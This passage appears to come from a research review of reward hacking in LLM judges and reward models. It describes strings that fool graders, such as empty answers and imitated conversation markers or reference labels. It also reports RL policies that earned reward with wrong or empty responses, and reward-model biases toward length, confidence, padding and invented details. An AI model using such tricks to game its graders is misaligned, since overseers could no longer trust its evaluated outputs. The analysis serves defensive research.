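Two further tests by Li and colleagues suggest at least two weaknesses. In the first, they placed each string after a wrong answer instead of using it as the whole response. The average rate for Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, fell from 100% to 23%, so its weakness seems to depend largely on the absence of an answer. Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama-3-8B, still had a rate of 58%. In the second, they dropped every string that contained a formatting marker, the name of a speaker, a label such as "answer", or a verdict word. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%,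 while Omni-Judge's fell from 30.4% to 1.4%.

Omni-Judge apparently treats part of the response as part of its own prompt, whereas Qwen3-30B accepts ordinary words that don't answer the question. Qwen3-30B accepted one common conversational word as a correct answer to 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the collection.

The new strings also show a limit of Zhao's repair. At least one of them fooled Multi-sub RM on 10.8% of MATH questions and 9.2% of GSM8K questions, and Master-RM on 9.6% and 8.9%. The 20,000 openings had nearly eliminated the original ten attacks but made almost no difference to these, which probably exploit a different weakness. When Li and colleagues repaired Multi-sub RM with their own method and searched again, they found 18 apparent successes. Fifteen imitated a label from the judge's prompt and supplied a false reference answer, one was correct, and two were ordinary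 grading errors.

The two teams got very different results with the specialised judges. Zhao and colleagues found that the blank alone fooled Omni-Judge on 49% of MATH questions and General-Verifier on 67%. Li and colleagues tried the same ten responses, which together fooled each judge on at most 0.01% of MATH questions. The teams may have run the judges differently, but neither paper resolves the conflict. Training runs by Li and colleagues give some support to both sets of results. With General-Verifier as the reward, about half of the policy's outputs were wrong answers that the judge approved, including many with no answer. Omni-Judge rejected the empty and meaningless responses that a similar policy produced.

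### Balancing the training attacks

The repair experiments by Li and colleagues are the most direct test so far of whether the variety of training attacks matters. For each judge, they built 10,000 training examples, half correct answers and half wrong. About a third of the wrong answers were bare attack strings, another third were attack strings inside a short phrase, and the rest were realistic wrong answers. They then trained a small set of added parameters and left the judge's original parameters unchanged.

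For Omni-Judge, the training attacks were 265 strings that the search had found on Llama models. Li and colleagues tested the repair on 572 other strings, found on Qwen and Gemma models. They sorted the training strings into nine classes, and two classes held 230 of the 265. One covers strings that imitate the start of a new conversation turn, and the other is a catch-all for short ordinary text. Five classes had just two strings each.

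They compared two ways of choosing attacks for the examples. Ordinary sampling gave every string the same chance, while balanced sampling first picked a class, each with the same chance, and then a string from it. Among the 1,666 bare-string examples, a class with two strings would appear about 13 times under ordinary sampling and 185 times under balanced. The table also includes repairs trained on smaller selections and on automatic groupings of the same 265 strings. Each figure is the share of 1,200 questions on which at least one of the 572 test strings fooled the judge.

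| Training attacks | Strings | Questions with a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 30.42% |
| Ordinary sampling | 265 | 32.25% |
| Balanced by class | 265 | 10.00% |
| One from each of five classes | 5 | 1.25% |
| One from each class, plus one | 10 | 3.99% |
| Spread across classes | 20 | 12.50% |
| Spread across classes | 50 | 99.92% |
| Ten most effective | 10 | 98.17% |
| Zhao's ten responses | 10 | 15.00% |
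| Balanced by response-vector group | 265 | 96.75% |
| Balanced by embedding group | 265 | 99.58% |

All of these repairs nearly eliminated false positives on the 265 training strings. A developer who tested only on those strings would have thought that every repair had worked, even though several made the judge far more vulnerable to new strings. The repair with five strings had the lowest false-positive rate, but it also made the judge reject about one correct answer in six. The repair with ten strings covering every class didn't have this problem, and it did far better than the one with the ten most effective strings. On its face, this strongly supports choosing strings for variety rather than effectiveness.

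One class of attack may account for most of the benefit of balancing, though. Balanced sampling cut the false-positive rate from 71.7% to 17.0% on Multi-subject RLVR and from 40.3% to 7.0% on GSM8K, but it barely changed the results on MATH and AIME. On Multi-subject RLVR, 99% of the test attacks that succeeded after ordinary sampling imitated the label of the reference answer, a class with only two strings in the training set. Showing those two strings more often might have worked as well as balancing all nine classes, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

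The failure with 50 strings, which left a rate of 99.92%, is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to the skewed selection, since 41 of the 50 strings (82%) came from two classes. But the full set of 265 was slightly more skewed, at 87%, and ordinary sampling from that set left a rate of only 32.25%, so skew alone can't account for the failure.

The gap between 3.99% and 98.17% might be due to chance in training. Each repair of Omni-Judge comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if Li and colleagues repeated the training. The measure can also exaggerate a small difference, because a single string that works on every question produces a rate of 100% even if the repair stops the other 571 strings. The gap could in principle come from a few strings, and average rates per string would show whether it does.

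Li and colleagues repeated the comparison between ordinary and balanced sampling with 3,954 strings from a new search on two of the models that the earlier search had not found there. At least one of these strings fooled Omni-Judge on 31.00% of questions after ordinary sampling and on 12.25% after balanced sampling. Most of the difference again came from Multi-subject RLVR, where the rates were 82% and 16%. The new results make it less likely that the benefit of balanced sampling depended on the particular test strings, but they do not measure variation between training runs because the comparison used the same two repaired judges.

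Balancing made almost no difference for the two judges built on Qwen models. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 98.33% to 0.42% with ordinary sampling and 0.58% with balanced sampling. Multi-sub RM had little room to improve because its rate started at 1.50%. It fell to 0.50% with ordinary sampling and 0.58% with balanced sampling. Li and colleagues also trained Multi-sub RM on 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings spread across classes, and the rate never exceeded 1%.

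They attribute the contrast with Omni-Judge to the more even mix of strings found on Qwen models. Another possibility is that nearly all the attacks on Qwen3-30B exploit one weakness, its acceptance of responses with no answer. If so, training the judge on almost any sample of them would have the same effect.

### Nine classes, but how many weaknesses?

Li and colleagues call their classes "mechanisms", but they defined them by visible features of the text. They read about 100 strings, noted recurring patterns, and wrote a short program that checks each string for particular markers and words. Of the 265 strings, 130 matched none of the patterns and went into the catch-all class. The number of classes therefore measures surface diversity, by the definitions used here.

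As evidence that the classes are objective, they report that two language models, given only the class names and one-line definitions, sorted the strings almost exactly as the program did (kappa of at least 0.93). This shows that different readers can apply the labels consistently, as we would expect for any labels that depend on obvious markers, but not that each class exploits a different weakness.

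Still, balancing the training data by these labels worked much better than balancing it by which questions each string succeeded on, though shared successes seem like more direct evidence of a shared weakness. Li and colleagues recorded each string's results on 1,200 questions and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the strings into nine groups based on those results. After training on equal numbers of examples from each group, the false-positive rate was still 96.75%. They conclude that attacks should not be grouped by their effects.

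The repair failed, but the group sizes in the paper's appendix suggest that it hardly tested whether response vectors can identify weaknesses. One group held 248 strings and the other eight held one each, which leaves nine of the 265 strings unaccounted for. Because the groups received equal exposure, each single string got about 185 bare-string examples, while the 248 strings in the large group shared another 185, less than one each. About 89% of these examples therefore came from eight unusual strings.

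The 248 strings in the large group may all exploit one weakness, which the text labels split into several classes. Or they may exploit different weaknesses that k-means could not separate because the verdicts varied too little, or varied mostly with the difficulty of the question. Correcting for difficulty, or collecting verdicts from several versions of the judge, might separate the strings better.

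Grouping by embeddings also failed, with a false-positive rate of 99.58%, three times the rate with ordinary sampling. It produced 11 groups of 9 to 59 strings, which mostly reflected language and format. Strings that imitate a new turn in the conversation were spread over five of them. Lopsided groups can't explain the failure, because equal exposure to groups of these sizes should not differ drastically from ordinary sampling. This is another reason to suspect that the repairs of Omni-Judge vary a lot from run to run.

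Some of the text labels may nevertheless correspond to real weaknesses. Language models use special markers to separate the speakers in a conversation, so a marker inside a response can plausibly change how a judge interprets the text around it. Seven of the nine classes consist of strings with such markers, and all seven could exploit the judge's failure to distinguish markers in the response from those that actually separate speakers. The imitated reference label may exploit a similar confusion without any special marker, and the strings in the catch-all class could exploit several unrelated weaknesses.

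Li and colleagues could settle much of this with a fix-transfer test, repairing Omni-Judge against one class at a time and testing each repaired judge on the other eight. One repair takes 24 minutes on a single H100 processor, so all nine would take under four hours, and five repeats of each would take less than a day. It would take less compute to test whether the seven classes belong together by removing special markers from responses before passing them to Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues tried such cleaning only on Qwen3-30B, where it had no effect.

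### Empty answers during reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also tested whether a repaired judge stays reliable when a policy trains against it. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, using either the original Qwen3-30B or a repaired version as the judge. The repair used ordinary sampling, so this experiment doesn't test whether balancing helps. They did ten runs with each judge on MATH and ten on GSM8K, and each run produced 8,000 responses.

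Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs had at least 200 false positives with the original judge, but none did with the repaired judge. Across all 20 runs, the original judge approved 13,190 wrong responses, 11,594 of them empty. The repaired judge approved only 74 empty responses. One GSM8K run accounted for 5,629 of the 13,190, so medians describe a typical run better. The median number of false positives fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K.

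The drop from 11,594 to 74 combines two effects. The repaired judge rejects more empty responses, and a policy that gets no reward for them is less likely to keep writing them. One GSM8K run helps separate the two, because its policy ended up writing almost only empty responses even with the repaired judge. The last 30 training steps contained 480 responses, but the judge approved only 68 wrong responses in the whole run, so it must have rejected at least about 86% of the empty responses in those steps.

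The repaired judge is unlikely to have simply become stricter about everything, because it approved more correct responses on GSM8K than the original did, an average of about 780 per run compared with about 690. These counts are calculated from each judge's false positives and its precision, the share of approved responses that were correct. The comparison is imperfect because the two judges graded different responses and the check for correctness only looked for the reference answer somewhere in the text. Having both judges grade the same responses would be better.

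Li and colleagues conclude that training on strings that imitate conversation markers also taught the judge to reject empty responses. It would be surprising for a fix to carry over to a different attack in this way, and the training data allow a simpler explanation. Every correct example contained the reference answer, and a third of the wrong examples were realistic wrong answers with no attack string. The judge could have learned to reject any response that lacks the reference answer, which would stop empty responses and most of the other attacks. Training a judge only on the correct and realistic wrong answers would show how much the attack strings contributed.

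A policy may also never find a weakness that a search finds easily. Before any repair, at least one of the 265 Llama strings fooled Omni-Judge on 99% of questions. But when the same small policy trained against the unrepaired Omni-Judge, it never wrote the strings that imitate a conversation, and the run did not collapse. A larger, 7-billion-parameter policy exploited Qwen3-30B less than the small one did, producing 96 to 191 false positives in each of three MATH runs.

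*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which weaknesses a policy will exploit. It sorts attacks into families by what the response mainly contains, such as nothing but symbols, and trains policies that already produce one string from a family about 4% of the time. The result for one string may not hold for its whole family, since even two punctuation marks had very different effects on GPT-4o.

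## Length, formatting and confident tone in reward models

Unlike a judge with a reference answer, a reward model usually scores an open-ended answer for overall quality, so many more features can affect the score. Researchers have identified several that influence scores without making answers better, including length, formatting, confident tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong).

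Length, formatting and confident tone are often correlated, so they may not be separate weaknesses. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, and an answer without caveats is both shorter and more confident. A reward model may reward each feature separately, as the made-up verifier did, or respond to a single quality that several features signal, such as apparent thoroughness.

### Changing one feature at a time

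Researchers usually measure a bias by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2026) made counterfactual pairs of answers this way for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models they tested preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and the models' choices differed from people's in about 40%.

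It is hard to change one feature and nothing else. Turning a paragraph into a list adds line breaks and usually changes the wording. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer makes it sound less confident and also adds seven words.

Researchers can sort existing pairs of answers instead of rewriting them, but then the features overlap even more. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which of two answers is better. For each feature, they chose the pairs where the better answer had less of it, since a reward model that favours the feature should do badly on them. The table shows how often the reward model FsfairX chose the better answer, before and after they subtracted a small penalty for each character from its scores.

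| The better answer has less or fewer of | Original score | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| Paragraph breaks | 75.6% | 86.6% |
| Words shared with the question | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| Bold text | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The penalty depends only on length, yet it helped even more with paragraph breaks than with length itself. This transfer suggests that length and paragraph breaks are one weakness, but the better answer in these pairs was probably often shorter as well as having fewer paragraphs. A length penalty would then have helped even if the reward model rewarded paragraph breaks separately. Testing pairs of equal length with different numbers of paragraphs would show whether it does. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs in which the better answer was longer.

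### Which biases a simple edit removes

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a separate fix for each of several biases. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's V2 series, one from AllenAI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa model.

Their repair works on the list of numbers, h, that a reward model computes from the question and answer just before it produces a score. To repair length bias, they averaged h over verbose answers, subtracted the average over concise answers to the same questions, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. This vector, called a linear probe, is the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones. They then replaced h with

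h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and computed the score from the rest.

The test for length bias used three answers to each of many grade-school maths questions: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored each correct answer above the wrong one. Without length bias, the rates for the concise and verbose answers would be equal.

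| Reward model | Concise, original | Verbose, original | Concise, repaired | Verbose, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favours long answers, and its apparent skill with verbose answers disappears once the probe removes the effect of length. The four newer models favour short answers. Their developers trained them not to favour length and seem to have overcorrected. Some of these models' drop on verbose answers may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced mistakes. The probe can't separate the effect of such mistakes from the effect of length, because it removes whatever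 distinguishes verbose answers from concise ones.

The probe for uncertainty was more effective. Adding the hedge quoted above to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average across the five models. After the repair, the hedge's effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

In DeBERTa, at least, length and confidence seem to be separate weaknesses. DeBERTa favours long answers but still lost 9.4 points when the correct answer included the hedge, so a penalty on length can't explain the loss. A reward model that marks down long answers, however, might mark down hedged ones because the hedge adds words.

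Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favoured answers in certain positions in a list. DeBERTa favoured the last option and the other four tended to favour the first. Probes reduced this bias substantially in DeBERTa but had little effect in some of the others.

The same repair worked less well on sycophancy. The researchers took questions on which a reward model preferred the correct answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to correct a mistake when the user was right. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B went from following wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time to 16.0%, but it also went from correcting its mistakes after right suggestions 57.0% of the time to 16.8%.

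The researchers also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as a resistant bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlations between style and score averaged only about 0.1, and the paper does not report a failed attempt to repair this bias. Separately, a classifier could identify styles from the reward models' internal numbers, but it did little better than chance after the researchers removed one direction. Roughly the same thing happened with length and uncertainty, which they class as simple biases.

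The biases may not be separate even though each has its own probe, because the probes may point in similar directions. The paper reports how each probe affects its target bias and accuracy on a general benchmark, but not how the length probe affects the penalty for hedging or how the hedging probe affects length bias. Testing this would need no new training and would directly measure whether a fix for one bias also reduces the other.

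### Linear reliance

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by many of the same researchers, provides a way to divide credit among features that occur together. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's linear reliance as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to its score. Let Φ be the list of an answer's features, such as length and confidence, and R the score. The linear reliance is

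g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where E is the average over a fixed set of test answers. This is ordinary regression with several variables at once. The coefficient for length measures how the score changes with length when the other listed features stay the same.

Suppose a reward model's score equals how confident the answer sounds, and that length and confidence each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. Length then also has a correlation of 0.6 with the score, which looks like a length bias. The regression correctly gives a reliance of 0 on length and 1 on confidence, but if the researcher left out confidence, it would give a reliance of 0.6 on length. Linear reliance can therefore show that two named biases are really one, but only if the researcher includes the feature that the score depends on.

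The definition also fails if one feature is an exact copy of another, because the matrix then has no inverse. If two features are nearly the same, the coefficients exist but are very imprecise. Above all, g depends on the test answers as well as the reward model, because the correlations between features can change with the set of answers.

The simplest repair for a bias towards feature i subtracts its contribution:

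repaired score = R − gᵢ × (feature i).

On the test answers, the reliance on feature i becomes exactly zero and the other coefficients stay the same, so a check on those answers will always show that the repair worked and had no side effects. The check provides no information about the answers a policy will write once it trains against the repaired reward.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

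In one such experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of group relative policy optimization, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer, and did four runs each with λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
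| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did a measure of sycophancy. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

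The researchers conclude that the length penalty shifted training pressure from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model lost 27.1 points of accuracy when correct answers included a hedge, so it was already biased toward confident answers. A length penalty also rewards dropping hedges, because they add tokens.

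The experiment does not show that overconfidence accounts for all the lost accuracy, though. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could reduce accuracy without any change in tone. Penalising confident wording as well as length could separate the two explanations. If accuracy still fell, the loss would come from brevity itself.

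### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the substitution

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if every answer in the set has a perfect quality label.

The reason is that the outcome of training depends on the model that training starts from. Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

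(probability under the starting model) × exp(R / β),

where β is the strength of that penalty. The test set may contain no answers from the starting model, so the same test results are compatible with many different starting models.

A simplified case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, that the reward is linear, and that it gives a points per unit of length. If we remove the credit for length, the average of any other quantity z in the trained model's answers changes by

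−(a / β) × cov(length, z),

where cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers. For example, if a / β is 0.5 and the covariance of length and confidence is −0.4, because the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the average confidence rises by 0.2. The same formula applies if z is the true quality of the answer. Four outcomes are then possible.

| The starting model's longer answers tend to be | Length and confidence are | Effect of removing the credit for length |
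|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unrelated | Quality rises and confidence stays the same (success) |
| Worse | Correlated | Quality rises but confidence changes too |
| Better | Correlated | Quality falls and confidence changes (harmful substitution) |
| Better | Unrelated | Quality falls and confidence stays the same (overcorrection) |

The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too. The full proof constructs four starting models in a similar setting.

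The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, not that they usually do. In the simplified case, a developer could estimate both covariances by sampling answers from the starting model before training. Lamparth and colleagues found such a correlation in 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the post, they found that replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. If the formula holds roughly for such models, a length penalty could make them more sycophantic.

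A companion theorem states what extra evidence is enough to identify the outcome correctly. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, then compares the average quality of their answers and the average of every other unwanted feature. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes, but developers can still use the result to decide what to measure. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, can replace a full training run.

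Even this evidence covers only the listed features. If optimization pressure moves to a feature that nobody measures, the repair will wrongly look successful. A developer also needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which is easy to get for trivia questions but not for open-ended advice.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. In five papers, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve others reported that answer quality improved after training or selection but did not track other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure quality at that stage.

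One repair they retested, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length across many answers and subtracts that trend. On answers to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But these correlations pool answers to different questions, whereas best-of-N selection compares answers to the same question. Within each question, the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from 0.088 to −0.228, so the repair replaced a slight bias towards long answers with a stronger bias towards short ones. On maths questions, it reduced the accuracy of answers chosen by the AllenAI model by 3.6 points.

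### What substitution means for fix transfer

Suppose a developer fixes a reward model so that it no longer rewards padding, but confident wrong answers from before the fix still score well. The fix-transfer test correctly shows that these answers exploit a separate weakness. However, the next policy may exploit that weakness far more often than the last one did, which the test does not measure.

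Substitution is therefore evidence that the two biases are at least partly separate. If a single flaw had caused both biases and the repair had removed it, the policy would have gained nothing from the other feature. A developer who sees attacks move from length to confidence should conclude that the verifier had at least two weaknesses, and that the first repair was an incomplete defence even if it fully fixed its target.

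To learn which weaknesses attacks exploit after a repair, the developer has to train a model against the repaired verifier, or use the verifier to select answers, and then examine the new high-scoring answers. Scoring those answers with the original verifier also helps. If it gave them undeserved credit too, the repair exposed an old weakness. Otherwise, the repair probably created a new one, as the correction by Huang and colleagues seems to have done when it made a reward model favour short answers.

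Reducing one bias in a reward model need not visibly increase another. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to reduce its dependence on several features at once, then trained two policies on it. Training on the edited model produced less unnecessary verbosity and less sycophancy than training on the original. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the verbosity rating fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and the sycophancy rating from 0.08 to 0.04, while quality rose slightly. However, the main results do not include a measure of confidence, which increased in the experiment with the length penalty.

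### The same feature can help or hurt

The results for DeBERTa and the newer models show that length can raise scores in one reward model and lower them in another. The direction can also differ between types of question within one model. Skywork-Llama-8B was less accurate when a correct maths answer was verbose, but on AlpacaEval its scores correlated positively with length (+0.13) among answers to the same request. Reward models therefore do not all share the same "length bias", and padding that works as an attack on one may lower an answer's score in another.

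Confidence and formatting may vary in the same way. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared an earlier Skywork reward model with ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 objectives. The effect sizes are differences in score divided by their standard deviation (Cohen's d), and positive values mean the reward model favoured the answer with more of the feature.

| Feature | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs tested |
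|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |

With only two pairs per feature, the signs could easily change with other examples, and Nadaf warns against reading much into the numbers. In the same paper, Nadaf built an internal direction for each of six concepts, much as Fein and colleagues built their probes, and added it to the model's activity. Adding the confidence direction raised Skywork's score, although the pairs suggested that Skywork penalizes confidence.

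Adding the direction for hedging raised the score by almost as much, even though hedging is the opposite of confidence. All six directions raised it, including those for verbosity, formality and agreement. The directions may share a component that has little to do with the traits they are named after, such as a general difference between fuller and sparser answers. If so, a repair that removed one direction would also weaken the effect of the others, and a researcher could mistake one weakness for six.

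Liu and colleagues give broader evidence that reward models differ. They prepared separate edits for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, then chose among them based on how strongly each feature affected the scores on each dataset. The choice varied with the dataset and the reward model. On JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for bias, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 point when they always used the edit that had worked best on other data, and by 6.0 points when they chose an edit for each reward model and dataset.

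Combining up to four edits raised the gain only to 6.9 points. On two other benchmarks, a single edit achieved 74% and 87% of the gain from the combination. Additional edits would add little if the named biases overlap, but also if one bias caused most of the errors in each dataset, so the small gains are weak evidence of overlap on their own. The features were hard to separate even with training data for each. On new answers, the correlation between a feature and the internal signal meant to represent it averaged only 0.55.

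### Six candidate weaknesses from 50 pairs

All these studies start with a list of features that people chose. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences, an approach related to automated searches for unknown biases. The explainer receives two answers, is told which one scored higher, and lists specific behaviours that might explain the difference.

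Another language model then tests each suggestion by editing both answers. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. The suggestion passes only if both scores change as expected. The researchers trained the explainer on the results so that it learned to make suggestions that pass.

For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43% to 45% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed on new pairs. Any score change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of suggestions would pass, so a single pass is only modest evidence that an explanation is right.

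To look for weaknesses, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by this reward model. They kept suggestions that passed the test and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the suggestions into six candidate weaknesses. The paper illustrates each weakness with a rewrite of the same six-word answer, so the lengths of the rewrites can be compared.

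| Candidate weakness | What the rewrite does | Words in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the point in other words | 24 |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal language | 9 |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates details from the user's question | 18 |
| Scope broadening | Mentions related topics | 23 |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses more definite wording | 6 |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a numerical confidence range | 20 |

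Five of the six rewrites make the answer longer, and four of them at least triple its length. A reward model that favoured length could therefore favour all five. These rewrites are illustrations, not the answers used in the tests, and the instructions for the test edits asked for length to stay as close to the original as possible. Still, it is hard to add context or a confidence range without adding words. A fair comparison would add as many neutral words to each original answer as its rewrite added.

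The final six also include two opposite changes in confidence, firmer wording and an explicit statement of uncertainty. Both may make an answer seem more expert. If the reward model responds to apparent expertise, a scale from hesitant to confident would not capture this shared effect, and a test that compared only hedged and direct answers could find no bias.

The number six depends on how broadly GPT-5.5 grouped the suggestions. In another analysis of the same reward model, which included preferences for good qualities as well as bad, a similar process produced 15 general patterns from 100 pairs. He and colleagues also checked the explainer's suggestions for each pair of answers for duplicates. Only 0.9% of comparisons exceeded a threshold for embedding similarity, but this measures only the surface diversity of the explanations.

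The researchers then repaired RM-Mistral-7B. They took pairs in which people preferred one answer, added one of the six behaviours to the other, and trained the reward model to keep favouring the answer people had preferred. After filtering, they had 775 such pairs, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

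| Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| JudgeBench (general ability) | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

The targeted pairs helped on both bias tests, although ordinary training produced most of the gain on RewardHackBench. Because they covered all six behaviours together, the results can't show whether the reward model had six weaknesses or fewer. Training on pairs for verbosity padding alone, then testing the other five behaviours at matched lengths, would show how many of them depend on length.

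## Searching for biases, and testing the search with planted ones

He and colleagues found six candidate weaknesses in one reward model, but nobody knows how many it has in total. Weakness coverage can't be calculated without that total, which is its denominator. An investigator can instead plant a known number of flaws in a verifier and count how many of them a search finds.

The result also gives an estimate of the natural flaws, without the record of repeated finds that the fuzzing estimates need. Suppose a search finds k of K planted flaws and also n natural ones. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the search has found a share k / K of each, so

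total natural flaws ≈ n × K / k.

If the search finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, the estimated total of natural flaws is 15. This assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the search has found 40% of them, and the true total is 30.

### A search that proposes biases in words

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that needs no list of candidate features. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model favours it and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. To measure this, a language model rewrites answers to add the feature and change as little else as possible. The reward model's bias is the average of

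score with the feature − score without it,

which must be above zero. The judge must prefer the version with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs. The search will therefore miss any bias that the judge shares.

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as everyday how-to guides and conspiracy theories. The reward model first scores answers from six open models. A language model then reads several answers to the same question, along with their scores, and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't mention reward-model biases in its instructions, since it might then propose biases described in its training data. They also reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest look like the worst. A language model then groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, which leaves 64.

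In each round, the search tests every proposal on rewritten answers and discards some of those that scored poorly with the reward model or well with the judge. It then keeps the proposals with the best combinations of the two scores, and a language model writes four variations of each. After five rounds, up to ten proposals remain per topic. These must pass a stricter test on new questions, with answers rewritten by three different models. Finally, the researchers read the remaining proposals and remove duplicates and any features that people would not mind.

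### Ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B

The researchers ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a Llama-based reward model that led a public benchmark at the time. Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen questions. They included invented quotations from officials, false claims that the assistant keeps learning from its conversations, and extra spaces between words. Ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

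The search found the extra spaces partly by luck. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Those lowered the reward model's score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. The variation after that, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91 on average, although the judge chose the spaced-out version in only 22% of pairs.

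Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy removed duplicates by comparing what the descriptions meant, which can't show whether two biases are one weakness. Their measure of a search's success has the same limitation. It adds up the strengths of the biases found, after multiplying each by

1 − (highest embedding similarity to any stronger bias).

Two descriptions of the same flaw can each count almost fully if their wording differs enough. Five rounds of refinement scored higher on this measure than a single round with the same total of 320 proposals, but the researchers ran each version only once.

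The researchers checked whether one of their descriptions was too narrow. They suspected that the invented quotations were a special case of a preference for made-up details, so they tested made-up details in general on questions about fictitious events. These details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of pairs. Another of the 17 candidates, a false claim to have searched for information, may well exploit the same weakness.

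The 17 descriptions may overlap more than this, since 14 of them involve adding a phrase, a sentence or more. In many of the paper's examples, the original answer is a one-sentence refusal and the rewrite adds a sentence to it, such as advice to see a mental health professional. The reward model might score almost anything above a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this.

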